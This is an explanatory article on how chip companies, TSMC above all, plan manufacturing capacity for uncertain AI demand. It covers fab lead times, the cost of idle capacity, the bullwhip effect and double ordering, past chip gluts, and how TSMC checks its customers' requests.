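# How chip companies plan for AI demand they cannot predict

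## Why AI chip capacity is decided years ahead

AI accelerators are the processors that do most of the arithmetic when a company trains an AI model or runs it for users. Data centres link thousands of them, and the industry measures the resulting capacity by the electrical power a site draws, in gigawatts. Nvidia, the best-known designer of accelerators, has no factories to make them, so other companies manufacture its chips. The plants and machines they use had to be ordered years earlier, when nobody knew how much computing power AI developers would want now.

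Lead time is the delay between deciding to add capacity and getting the first useful output from it. It ranges from months at one end of the supply chain to most of a decade at the other, and this difference is the root cause of the planning problem.

### From order to data centre

The chain starts when an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic decides how much computing power to rent and for how many years. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel put the rent at roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were each using two to two and a half gigawatts at the time. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain, and most of his figures are the firm's own estimates.

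Much of that capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hyperscaler decides where to build, how much electricity to secure and which chips to install. The resulting spending on long-lived assets, such as buildings and machines, is called capital expenditure, or capex, and the company charges it against profits over several years. SemiAnalysis forecast about $600 billion of capex in 2026 for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together.

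The hyperscaler gets its accelerators from a chip designer. Nvidia and AMD sell their own chips, while Broadcom helps Google turn its own design, the TPU, into a finished product. The designer decides how many wafers to order and on which node. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once, and a node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, its newest in 2026, use N3, the 3-nanometre node of the Taiwanese company TSMC.

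TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies to sell. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers and none under its own name. TSMC decides how many fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) to build, where to put them and which node each will run.

A processor from TSMC also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Its makers, including SK Hynix and Samsung, decide for themselves how much to expand. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators requires 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometre node and 170,000 memory wafers.

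Logic and memory fabs both depend on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML decides how many machines to build, and its suppliers of lenses and light sources have to decide how many of those to make. Once the fabs have made the chips, packaging plants join processor and memory in one unit, server makers fit the units into racks, and the hyperscaler installs the racks.

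No one in this chain sets total capacity. Each company commits its own money, mostly based on orders from the next company along. Some now look further along the chain. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in January, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that cloud providers, his customers' customers, were asking TSMC directly for capacity.

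### Lead times

A data centre takes less than a year to build, according to Patel, and Amazon's fastest took eight months. Power has to be arranged further ahead. Patel said a big chunk of Google's roughly $180 billion in capex for 2026 goes on deposits for turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another chunk on data centres for 2027. A cloud provider told Wei that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was now silicon from TSMC.

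A fab takes two to three years to build. In the January call, an analyst asked whether TSMC's 2026 capex, just set at $52 billion to $56 billion, might bring supply and demand closer to balance in 2027. Wei replied that its contribution to supply would be "almost none" in 2026 and a little in 2027. TSMC was spending for supply in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, it would focus on getting more wafers out of its existing fabs, partly by converting 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre work.

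The company's capacity plan fits that answer. TSMC gave the same capacity figure for 2025 and 2026, 17 to 18 million wafers a year (counted as 12-inch equivalents), despite record spending. The total includes both old and new nodes, and TSMC has been cutting some of its oldest lines, so the advanced capacity that AI chips use could still be growing. Still, the flat total shows how little of a year's capital spending adds to wafer capacity in the same year.

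Individual projects roughly match the two-to-three-year range. By January 2026 TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab, but it did not expect volume production until the second half of 2027 because it still had to move in and install the machines. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October call, reported that the company had narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027. On the same call TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, well under two years after the announcement. TSMC already runs fabs in Tainan, knows the node well and may have begun preparing before the announcement, so this schedule is probably close to the fastest possible.

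A chip designer that cannot get enough wafers from one foundry will struggle to switch quickly to another. According to Wei, a customer needs two to three years of preparation before it can design a product for today's most advanced technology, then another one to two years to raise output to full volume. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to stress how slow a switch would be. But he had already said in his prepared remarks on the same call that TSMC now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance.

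The node itself has the longest lead time. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in July, Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity for it and ramp it up. A14 is the next full step after the 2-nanometre node, N2, and TSMC plans volume production for 2028. That puts the start of work on A14 between 2021 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the basic choices behind the chips of 2028 were therefore made before or around the time today's demand for AI first became visible.

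These periods overlap, since a customer can design its chip while the foundry builds the fab, so they should not be added together. Even so, demand can grow faster than a foundry can build. Patel gave the example of Anthropic adding $6 billion of revenue a month for ten more months, or $60 billion in all. At the profit margins last reported in the press, serving those customers would take about $40 billion of computing. At $10 billion a gigawatt, Anthropic would need four more gigawatts within the year, nearly double what it already had, not counting any increase for research or for training new models. A fab approved at the start of those ten months would still be under construction at the end.

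Google ran into the same limit, though it was much richer. According to Patel, who says he pieced the story together from order data, Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to sell chips to Anthropic. Google's own AI products then took off, and it went back to TSMC for more. TSMC said it was sold out. It could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026, but any further increase would have to be discussed for 2027.

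For some years the industry could ease such limits by moving capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Patel thinks most of the capacity that could be moved already has been, because Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. If he is right, further growth has to come from new fabs and must wait for them to be built.

### Why an idle fab loses money

Spare fabs would make long lead times matter less, but they are expensive to keep because the owner bears most of a fab's cost whether or not it produces any wafers. The owner pays for clean rooms and machines before the first sale. Engineers, maintenance and filtered air cost nearly as much at half output as at full output. Only the costs of silicon, chemicals and some of the electricity vary much with the number of wafers.

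Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's purchase price over its useful life. TSMC charges equal amounts each year (the straight-line method), starting when the asset is ready for use, over five years for machinery and ten to twenty for buildings. In 2025 its depreciation was NT$680 billion (New Taiwan dollars), and its total cost of revenue was NT$1,528 billion. Some of the depreciation will belong to research and other activities, so it makes up at most about 45 percent of the cost of making chips. The rest includes the fabs' wages and upkeep.

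A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion, with $15 billion for machines that last five years and $5 billion for a building that lasts ten. Annual depreciation is $3 billion on the machines and $0.5 billion on the building. Staff and upkeep add another $0.5 billion a year, which brings annual fixed costs to $4 billion. At full output, the fab sells $8 billion of wafers a year and uses $1 billion of materials and power.

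| Capacity in use | Sales ($bn) | Variable costs ($bn) | Fixed costs ($bn) | Profit or loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

The owner breaks even at about 57 percent of capacity if prices hold steady, but a glut tends to push prices down. If prices fall 20 percent, the profit at three-quarters of capacity drops from $1.25 billion to $50 million. The owner would still keep the machines running, because each wafer would sell for far more than its materials cost, and so the extra supply would stay on the market.

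By the sixth year, the machines are fully depreciated. Fixed costs fall to $1 billion, and even a half-empty fab earns $2.5 billion. The main risk is therefore in the first five years of production, which begin only after the lead time. Machines that TSMC pays for in 2026 and starts using in 2028 will not be fully depreciated until 2033. TSMC already carries a good deal of this risk. At the end of 2025, it had NT$1.52 trillion in unfinished buildings and machines still under installation, about 41 percent of the book value of all its property, plant and equipment. Depreciation on these assets had not begun. TSMC has more room for error than the hypothetical fab, with a gross profit of 60 percent of revenue in 2025, but it earned that margin during a shortage, and the margin may not hold in a glut.

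### Transformative AI and the position in December 2026

All of this applies to ordinary growth in demand. A harder case is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who use the term usually picture a large jump in economic growth. The definition concerns effects rather than abilities, so an AI system that outdoes experts at many tasks isn't transformative if the economy carries on much as before.

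Such a jump in growth would be especially awkward for chip companies because fabs take years to build. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, a rate chosen only for illustration, it doubles in a little over two and a half years, which is about how long TSMC needs to build one fab. If a foundry waited for its orders to rise before buying machines, the economy would be about twice as large by the time those machines were running.

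The question is pressing because AI capabilities and chip shortages are now growing together, and both affect the rental price of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to run over five years. It rented for around $2 an hour in 2024, and with much faster chips on sale by 2026, that price would normally have fallen to about $1. Instead, some AI developers signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. Patel's explanation is that newer models do more valuable work on the same chip, while buyers cannot get enough of the newer chips.

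Reporting on TSMC's October call, 박 (2026) wrote in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even though it has nearly 20 fabs under construction. Wei said that customers kept raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Investors worried instead that demand would fall short. Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of the call, amid talk of slower AI development and doubts about who would pay for all the data centres.

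Neither the shortage nor the share prices show how much demand there will be when the new fabs open. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the interview, summarised the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "data center of geniuses" in about two years and certainly within five. Counting from early 2026, that is some time between 2028 and 2031. TSMC's 2026 spending is for fabs that start up at the beginning of that period, and the fabs it approves in 2027 and 2028 will supply chips for most of the rest of it.

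## Why customers' orders are a poor guide to demand

Customers have several reasons to ask a foundry for more than they need, and a shortage gives them another. Yet their requests are the natural starting point for a foundry that has to commit money in 2026 for demand in 2028. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the standard account of this problem, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Companies' orders tend to vary more than their sales, and the variation grows at each step up the supply chain from the final buyer.

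*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's version for managers from the same year, traces the name to Procter & Gamble. Babies used the company's nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only a little, but distributors' orders varied a good deal, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials varied even more. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern with printers. Resellers' orders varied more than their sales, and the printer division's orders for chips varied even more.

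### How orders outgrow needs

Lee and colleagues start from an idealised buyer that does not use past sales to forecast, pays nothing to place an order, always faces the same price, and has a supplier that can always deliver after a fixed delay. This buyer reorders whatever it sold in the last period, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. If any of these four conditions fails, orders can become more variable than sales.

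Forecasting alone is enough to do it. In the model, a share ρ of any change in sales carries over into the next period, and goods take v periods to arrive. The buyer's best order is then

order = latest sales + m × (latest sales − previous sales), where m = ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(v+1).

The buyer replaces what it sold and adds a multiple of the latest change, because it expects part of that change to last until the goods arrive. The longer the delay, the larger the multiple. With ρ set at 0.8 and periods of one quarter, both chosen for illustration, the formula gives these results:

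| Delivery delay | Rise in the order after sales rise by 10 units | Variance of orders relative to sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.6 times |
| One year | 37 | 5.0 times |
| Two years | 45 | 7.2 times |

The buyer is behaving sensibly, but a supplier that mistakes an extra 45 units for a lasting rise in demand will badly overestimate what the buyer needs. If the supplier then forecasts from those orders in the same way, it passes on a still larger swing to its own suppliers. The model assumes that a buyer can return surplus goods for free. Lee and colleagues concede that this assumption matters more when delays are long, so the bottom row is the least realistic.

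Order costs and price changes have simpler effects. A company that orders once a month to save on paperwork or freight sends its supplier one large order and then nothing until the next month. A company that expects prices to rise buys early and then stops until it has used up its stock. Memory buyers in 2026 have had plenty of reason to buy early, because the price of DDR5, the standard type of PC memory, has doubled (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*).

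### The rationing game

The remaining cause is the most important one for AI chips. When a supplier cannot meet all its orders, it often gives each customer the same fraction of what the customer asked for, so customers who expect a shortage ask for more than they need.

Suppose three buyers each need 100 units and the supplier can make 300, which is enough for all of them. But each buyer has heard that customers will get only half of what they order, so each orders 200. The supplier receives orders for 600 units and divides its 300 in proportion to the orders. Every buyer receives 100, half its order, and concludes that the rumour was true.

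| Orders from the three buyers | Total orders | Supply | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 300 | 100, 100, 100 |
| 200, 200, 100 | 500 | 300 | 120, 120, 60 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 600 | 300 | 100, 100, 100 |

Buyers inflate their orders because a buyer that orders only what it needs while the others double their orders goes 40 units short, as the middle row shows. If all three double their orders, each gets the same number of units as if none had, but the supplier now thinks demand is twice its capacity. If it expands to make 600 units, the buyers will take 300 and cancel the rest, leaving half its capacity idle. The hypothetical fab described earlier lost $500 million a year at half output.

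A real shortage makes the inflation worse. If the supplier could make only 150 units, the three buyers would get 50 each, a quarter of what they had ordered, and next time they might order 400. In Lee and colleagues' formal model, the risk of a surplus limits this inflation. Buyers order before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce, so a buyer that asks for too much may receive all of it and have to pay to store the excess. Lee and colleagues prove that each buyer still orders at least as much as it would with a guaranteed supply, and strictly more under mild conditions. Free cancellation removes the risk of a surplus, which is why they list generous cancellation and return policies among the causes of such gaming.

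Customers start inflating their orders only when demand is rising, so orders are least reliable just when a company is deciding whether to expand. Lee and colleagues conclude that orders may then have "little or even negative" information value for the supplier. The distortion also grows along the supply chain, because a retailer that fears its wholesaler will run short inflates its order, and the wholesaler inflates the total again.

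Several times in the 1980s, computer makers expected a shortage of DRAM, the working memory of PCs and servers. They double-ordered, placing the same order with several suppliers, buying from whichever delivered first and cancelling the rest. Later, when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged and its managers couldn't tell which ones were real. Resellers cancelled many of them once the rationing ended, leaving the company with millions of dollars in costs for surplus stock and unneeded capacity. Motorola reported record earnings for the last quarter of 1994, thanks partly to phone distributors that had over-ordered to avoid another Christmas shortage. Its shares fell almost 10 percent when investors found out about the over-ordering.

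Researchers disagree about how rational this behavior is. In experiments with a simulated beer supply chain, the management scholar John Sterman found that players kept ordering because they forgot about goods already on the way. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens, but show that fully rational buyers would produce a bullwhip too. Training would fix most of the problem if forgetting were the only cause, but if Lee and colleagues are right, companies have to change the incentives. A supplier can ration by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, or check demand with the final buyers, as TSMC does when it talks to cloud providers. It can also make orders hard to cancel. But Lee and colleagues admit that better information does not determine which customers should go without when the shortage is real.

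### What equipment suppliers do with forecasts

Chip companies do the same with the firms that build their machines. Two studies with overlapping authors measured the results using private records from around 2000. Both cover soft orders, the forecasts that a chip maker shares with a supplier before it commits to buy.

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) examines a dominant chip maker's orders from one of the largest equipment suppliers. Each quarter, the chip maker forecast how many machines it would buy in each of the next seven quarters. Of 143 soft orders, it cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of another 76. Only 24, about one in six, went through on the original date.

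The chip maker had good reason to forecast high. A missing machine could delay a whole fab, while an unwanted soft order cost it nothing directly. The supplier needed about four and a half months on average to build a machine, but customers wanted delivery within three, so it had to start building before the firm order arrived or deliver late. If it started too early, it might have to store a finished machine or bear the cost of a cancelled one.

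Cohen and colleagues assumed that the supplier had timed its work to minimise its expected costs, then looked for the relative costs that best explained when it finished 100 machines. With the cost of delay set at 1, they estimated the cost of holding a finished machine at 3.03 and the cost of cancellation at 2.11. The supplier acted as if finishing early were about three times as bad as finishing late.

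That was the opposite of what was best for the two companies together, because storing a machine costs far less than the output a fab loses while it waits for one. But the supplier paid for storage, while the chip maker lost the output. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, the average delay was a little under 0.4 months. Doubling the penalty for lateness shortened it by only 0.15 months, and halving both the holding and cancellation costs had about the same effect.

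The exact weights are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the assumption that the supplier was optimising, and on estimated starting dates, since it kept no record of when it began each machine. The model explained 40 percent of the variation in finishing times. The cancellations and changed dates, which don't depend on the model, are enough to show why a supplier would hesitate.

Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed one very large chip maker and 78 of its suppliers. They collected 3,031 soft orders between September 1999 and July 2001, of which 53.2 percent became firm. The market went from boom to collapse in that period, so the share of cancelled orders is probably higher than normal. The researchers first estimated which soft orders became firm, then how long the supplier took to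 deliver, allowing for the machine's price and technology, the delivery time the chip maker requested and the state of the market.

Suppliers made the chip maker wait longer when its forecasts kept changing. For each month the chip maker moved an order's delivery date, the expected wait grew by about a quarter of a month. Suppliers that had seen many changes to its other recent orders were slower even with orders whose delivery dates had not changed.

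Cancellations did more damage. In an upturn, the estimated delay rose from 19.5 days for a chip maker with no recent cancellations to 91.2 days for one that had cancelled 45 percent of its orders. In a downturn, it rose only from 7.6 to 14.1 days. (The paper's wording is loose, but this reading matches its summary figure of 1.59 extra days per percentage point, which holds only for upturns.) A busy supplier has other customers to serve, so a reputation for phantom orders lengthens a buyer's wait most when machines are scarce.

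The chip maker retaliated in turn by cancelling more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues report that each week of past lateness raised the probability of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but this appears to be a mistake. Their coefficient of 0.19 raises the odds of cancellation by about a fifth, which changes the probability by at most about five points, and they measured lateness in months, not weeks. The direction of the effect still supports their main finding that each side responded to the other's bad behaviour by behaving badly itself. The chip maker later redesigned its system to forecast in ranges, such as 5 to 10 machines in a year, so that suppliers could at least see how unsure it was.

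### Three booms and their gluts

Executives running chip companies in 2026 have lived through several rounds of this. Figures from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's data body, show how far sales fell in three of them:

| Years | World chip sales ($bn) | Change | Change in memory sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2001 | 204 to 139 | −32% | about −50% |
| 2018 to 2019 | 469 to 412 | −12% | about −33% |
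| 2022 to 2023 | 574 to 527 | −8% | about −29% |

In 2000, internet and telecoms companies could not get network equipment fast enough. Cisco, the largest maker, struggled to find components and made large commitments to suppliers to secure them. Press accounts later described customers placing the same order with Cisco and its rivals. Then many of those customers ran out of money. Cisco's quarterly sales fell 30 percent, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion, and in the spring of 2001 it took a charge of $2.25 billion for inventory it no longer expected to sell.

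The damage grew as it moved up the supply chain. TSMC ran at less than half its capacity for part of 2001. Sales of chip-making equipment fell 41 percent that year, from $47.7 billion to $28 billion, and roughly another 30 percent in 2002, according to the trade association SEMI. Double ordering cannot explain the whole decline, because final demand for network equipment also collapsed. But sales of chip-making equipment fell much further than chip sales, as the bullwhip effect would predict.

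In the slump of 2018 and 2019, cloud companies and phone makers, which had stocked up on memory during a shortage, stopped buying while they used it up. Samsung's chip profits fell by about two-thirds in 2019, and SK Hynix's operating profit fell by 87 percent. Micron, the largest American memory maker, cut its planned capital spending for fiscal 2019 from $10.5 billion to about $9 billion.

Cryptocurrency miners were buying Nvidia's gaming cards in shops, so some of the apparent demand from gamers came from miners. When cryptocurrency prices fell, miners stopped buying and cards piled up at retailers. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 24 percent lower than a year before, and it set aside $270 million for surplus inventory over the fiscal year. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million, without admitting or denying the finding, to settle a charge by the US securities regulator that it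 had failed to tell investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming growth. Unlike phantom orders, these sales were real, but they were just as poor a guide to what gamers would buy the following year.

The pandemic brought the most widespread shortage. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders in early 2020 and had to wait behind other buyers when sales recovered, and buyers of all kinds began to hold larger stocks. By mid-2022 demand for phones, PCs and graphics cards was falling. Nvidia's gaming revenue dropped 44 percent in a single quarter, and the company took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and for supplies it had promised to buy. For the full fiscal year, such provisions came to about $2.2 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, compared with about 2 percent in the cryptocurrency slump. Nvidia took a larger charge of $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025, but that was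 because an American export rule blocked sales of its H20 chip to China.

Memory makers fared worse. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won (more than $11 billion) and SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, including $1.8 billion of inventory write-downs, and cut its capital spending from $12 billion to $7 billion. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, while Samsung kept its chip spending roughly level.

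Even contracts meant to prevent cancellations failed to hold customers to their orders. Microchip, which makes small control chips for cars and other machines, started a programme in 2021 that gave customers priority in return for firm long-term orders. When the shortage turned into a glut, the company scrapped the programme and cancelled customers' commitments or postponed them for years, according to 张. Its chairman, Steve Sanghi, said in November 2025 that Microchip would never force customers to buy things they did not need.

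These years suggest discounting orders placed during a shortage, but the timing of SK Hynix's cut is a reason not to do so too mechanically. The industry read too much into the orders of 2021, and probably into the cancellations of 2022 as well. ChatGPT came out about a month after the cut. Fabs take so long to build that capacity memory makers chose not to start in 2023 would have arrived in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies were short of it.

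### Are AI companies double ordering?

As of late 2026, most of the conditions for a rationing game are in place. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that supply of Nvidia's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. An unconfirmed report, *Samsung memory production capacity reportedly booked through 2029* (One Percent Lows, 2026), says the big memory makers can meet only 60 to 70 percent of demand. Customers who believe such figures have good reason to order more than they need.

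The reported figures may reflect inflated orders. If memory makers could meet 80 percent of customers' real needs, but customers had inflated their orders by 23 percent, the makers would be filling 65 percent of orders, which is in the middle of the reported range. The real shortfall would be 20 percent, little more than half the 35 percent that the orders implied.

Some companies are buying ahead. Kuo (2026) reports in *AI chip demand squeezes capacity, Data Image secures 1-year supply* that the display maker Data Image has been building up stock and has already secured materials for the first half of 2027. According to Wang, a Japanese distributor has stopped taking new customers because it cannot fully supply its existing ones. Rationing supply according to past business gives existing customers less to gain from inflating their orders, but the customers turned away will try every other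 supplier they can find. Both cases concern ordinary electronics, which has lost capacity to AI, so they are weak evidence of how AI buyers behave.

Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, describes delays in construction, power and permits for AI data centres that could defer hundreds of billions of dollars in capex, while demand for chips keeps rising. If buyers cannot install chips as fast as they order them, some orders only reserve a place in the queue, though they could also be sensible early orders for sites that will open late. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, argues that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

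Nvidia's funding of its customers also distorts orders. Martin notes that the company has increasingly used its own money to help AI developers and other influential buyers buy the chips they want. Those customers may well need every chip, but their orders depend partly on Nvidia's willingness to fund them. Telecoms equipment makers similarly lent to their customers before the 2001 collapse.

*The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) applies the term to a shortage that has moved since 2023 from AI processors to memory, ordinary processors and disk drives. That sequence doesn't by itself show a bullwhip, which Lee and colleagues define as orders varying more than final demand. Shortages could also spread from part to part because AI developers' real demand for complete servers has grown.

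Memory makers' shares fell in September 2026 after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him. SK Hynix lost 6.4 percent in a day. Yet an unnamed person in the memory industry told 박 (2026), in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라"*, that customers were still asking for more and that nobody had signalled a cut. This is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because in the rationing game customers hold on to their inflated orders for as long as the shortage lasts, as Hewlett-Packard's resellers did, and cancel afterwards.

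Long-term contracts are better evidence of demand, because a customer that has to pay for what it orders has less reason to exaggerate. These contracts now cover up to 70 percent of the big memory makers' capacity (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). But even firm commitments can overstate demand, as those of Microchip's customers did.

The strongest evidence against a large share of orders being phantom is the rental price of chips already in use. If AI companies had been hoarding accelerators, some of those chips should have ended up on the rental market and pushed prices down. But Patel reported that some developers were paying more to rent Nvidia's four-year-old H100 in early 2026 than it had cost in 2024. Those customers wanted computing power immediately, but their willingness to pay for it doesn't show whether the orders for 2028 are equally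 sound. Only the customers know how many of those orders overlap.

Double ordering is also harder for some products than for others. Nvidia cannot place the same wafer order with TSMC and Intel and take whichever arrives first, because it would need years to prepare a design for each. Its customers can double order more easily. A cloud company can order from both Nvidia and AMD while expanding its use of in-house chips, and an AI developer can negotiate with several cloud companies for the same gigawatt of capacity. Ordinary DRAM is the easiest to order twice because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sell nearly interchangeable versions, much as DRAM suppliers did in the 1980s, when computer makers placed duplicate orders.

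## How TSMC turns requests for chips into a capacity plan

TSMC can see overlapping requests better than its customers can, because nearly every company that designs advanced AI chips uses its fabs. It still has to decide how much to trust those requests. In January 2026, when an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, about investors' fears of an AI bubble, he replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and Wei said it would be "a big disaster" to do so without care.

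TSMC plans capacity continuously rather than once a year. It adds up its customers' product plans, compares the total with its own estimate of the market, questions the cloud providers that will install the chips, and checks that those companies have the money, buildings and power to use them. Its managers then judge how much capacity to build. Outsiders know about this process mostly from what Wei and Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, tell analysts each quarter, though they don't disclose most of the numbers.

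### Why the requests add up to too much

The bottom-up half of the process starts with customers' product plans. Customers begin working with TSMC two to three years before they need wafers, so TSMC knows which chips they plan to make, on which node and roughly when. A product plan is harder to inflate than an order because the customer has to pay engineers to work on each design. In October, Wei said more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage, 张 reported. But TSMC has only the customer's own forecast of how many chips it will sell.

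The top-down half starts with the whole market. In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which makes models process many more tokens, the pieces of text they read and write. In July he added that these AI agents also increase the need for ordinary processors alongside the accelerators. TSMC uses trends like these to estimate how much silicon its markets will need. It does the same for weaker markets. In October it was planning cautiously for consumer electronics in 2027 because components had become so expensive.

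TSMC can compare customers' requests with its own estimate of the power supply. Suppose customers together ask for 1.5 million N3 wafers for AI accelerators in some future year, while TSMC expects cloud providers to have power for 20 gigawatts of new accelerators. At Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, those accelerators would need 1.1 million wafers. More than a quarter of the requested wafers would be for accelerators that TSMC doesn't expect cloud providers to be able to power. TSMC could not tell from the totals alone which customers had asked for too many, or whether its own power estimate was too low.

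In July, a JPMorgan analyst asked Wei how TSMC decides how much to build. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that his customers were all very aggressive because that is a chief executive's job. TSMC therefore had to judge for itself how much of their total demand to accept.

This differs from the rationing game, in which buyers knowingly ask for more than they need. Suppose three chip designers expect to win 60, 35 and 25 percent of the market for accelerators. Any one of them could be right, but together they are planning for 120 percent of the market. Penalties for cancelling orders would do little to correct the total, because each designer believes its own number. A supplier can correct the total only if it sees most of the forecasts. A foundry that served just one of the three couldn't tell whether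 its customer's forecast was too high.

TSMC also considers its competitors whenever it plans capacity, Wei said on the same call, since customers that cannot get enough wafers have a reason to try Samsung or Intel. He gave no figure for how much TSMC subtracts from the total, and admitted that the judgement "might not be correct".

Whatever the size of the discount, the remaining demand is more than TSMC can meet. An analyst from Deutsche Bank told Wei that his peers assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50 percent above supply, and asked if the true figure was much larger. Wei said only that the gap was very big. The discount therefore probably has little effect on how many advanced wafers TSMC makes in 2026 or 2027, when it will be running its advanced fabs at full capacity anyway, but it matters for the fabs that TSMC has not yet started.

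### Checking the cloud providers and their buildings

Before TSMC set its 2026 budget, Wei spent three or four months talking to customers and then to all the big cloud providers. The providers showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and their financial returns. One said AI had improved its social media software and was bringing in more customers. Wei also checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich", richer than TSMC. He had some evidence from TSMC's own fabs too, where AI had raised productivity by 1 or 2 percent.

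Talking to the final buyers, as Lee and colleagues recommend, avoids the distortion that chip designers' orders add. Checking buyers' finances would have caught part of the problem in 2000, when many buyers of network equipment were short of money, but not the memory slump of 2018 and 2019, when the cloud companies had plenty of money but too much memory in stock.

Cloud providers are also biased sources, because they want more chips and a glut would cost TSMC far more than it would cost them. The provider that called silicon the bottleneck in January also told Wei not to worry about anything else. Wei said that TSMC checked anyway, looking at power supplies, the turbines and nuclear plants behind them, racks, and cooling systems, and that everything was "so far, so good".

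By July, Wei said, TSMC was tracking data centres' buildings, locations and racks to make sure that its chips would not end up in inventory. In October he said that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at data centres in the United States. According to 张, Wei said the results were good so far and the cloud providers were well prepared.

However, ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian-language article on the inspections, cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. Both accounts could be accurate if the late projects belong mainly to smaller developers and TSMC's teams visited the big cloud providers. But Wei was speaking to investors on a day when chip shares were falling, so he had good reason to emphasise the good news.

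Site visits also reveal only near-term demand. Patel's figure of less than a year to build a data centre fits only the fastest projects. Large ones usually take one and a half to three years, so one that was half finished in October 2026 indicates demand for chips in 2027 or early 2028. TSMC's new spending is mostly for chips in 2028 and later, and few of the data centres that will house them exist yet. Early payments for power, such as Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, are a better guide to demand in those years. TSMC can use the inspections to check whether its present customers are hoarding chips, but not to decide whether to build another fab.

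### Getting more wafers before the new fabs open

While it waits for new fabs, TSMC can increase supply in several ways. The most important is to convert equipment in Tainan from the 5-nanometre node, N5, to N3. Many machines can serve both nodes, so this is much faster than building a fab, but every converted machine stops making N5 wafers. TSMC eases that loss by shifting work among N3, N5 and the older N7 where it can.

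TSMC also tries to raise the output of each fab. Its total capacity is about 17 million wafers a year, so a 1 percent productivity gain adds about 170,000 wafers, spread over old and new nodes. Wei calls such gains free, because TSMC has already paid for the machines. In April TSMC said it would close two of its oldest fabs, which use smaller wafers, and use the space for work that supports its most advanced chips.

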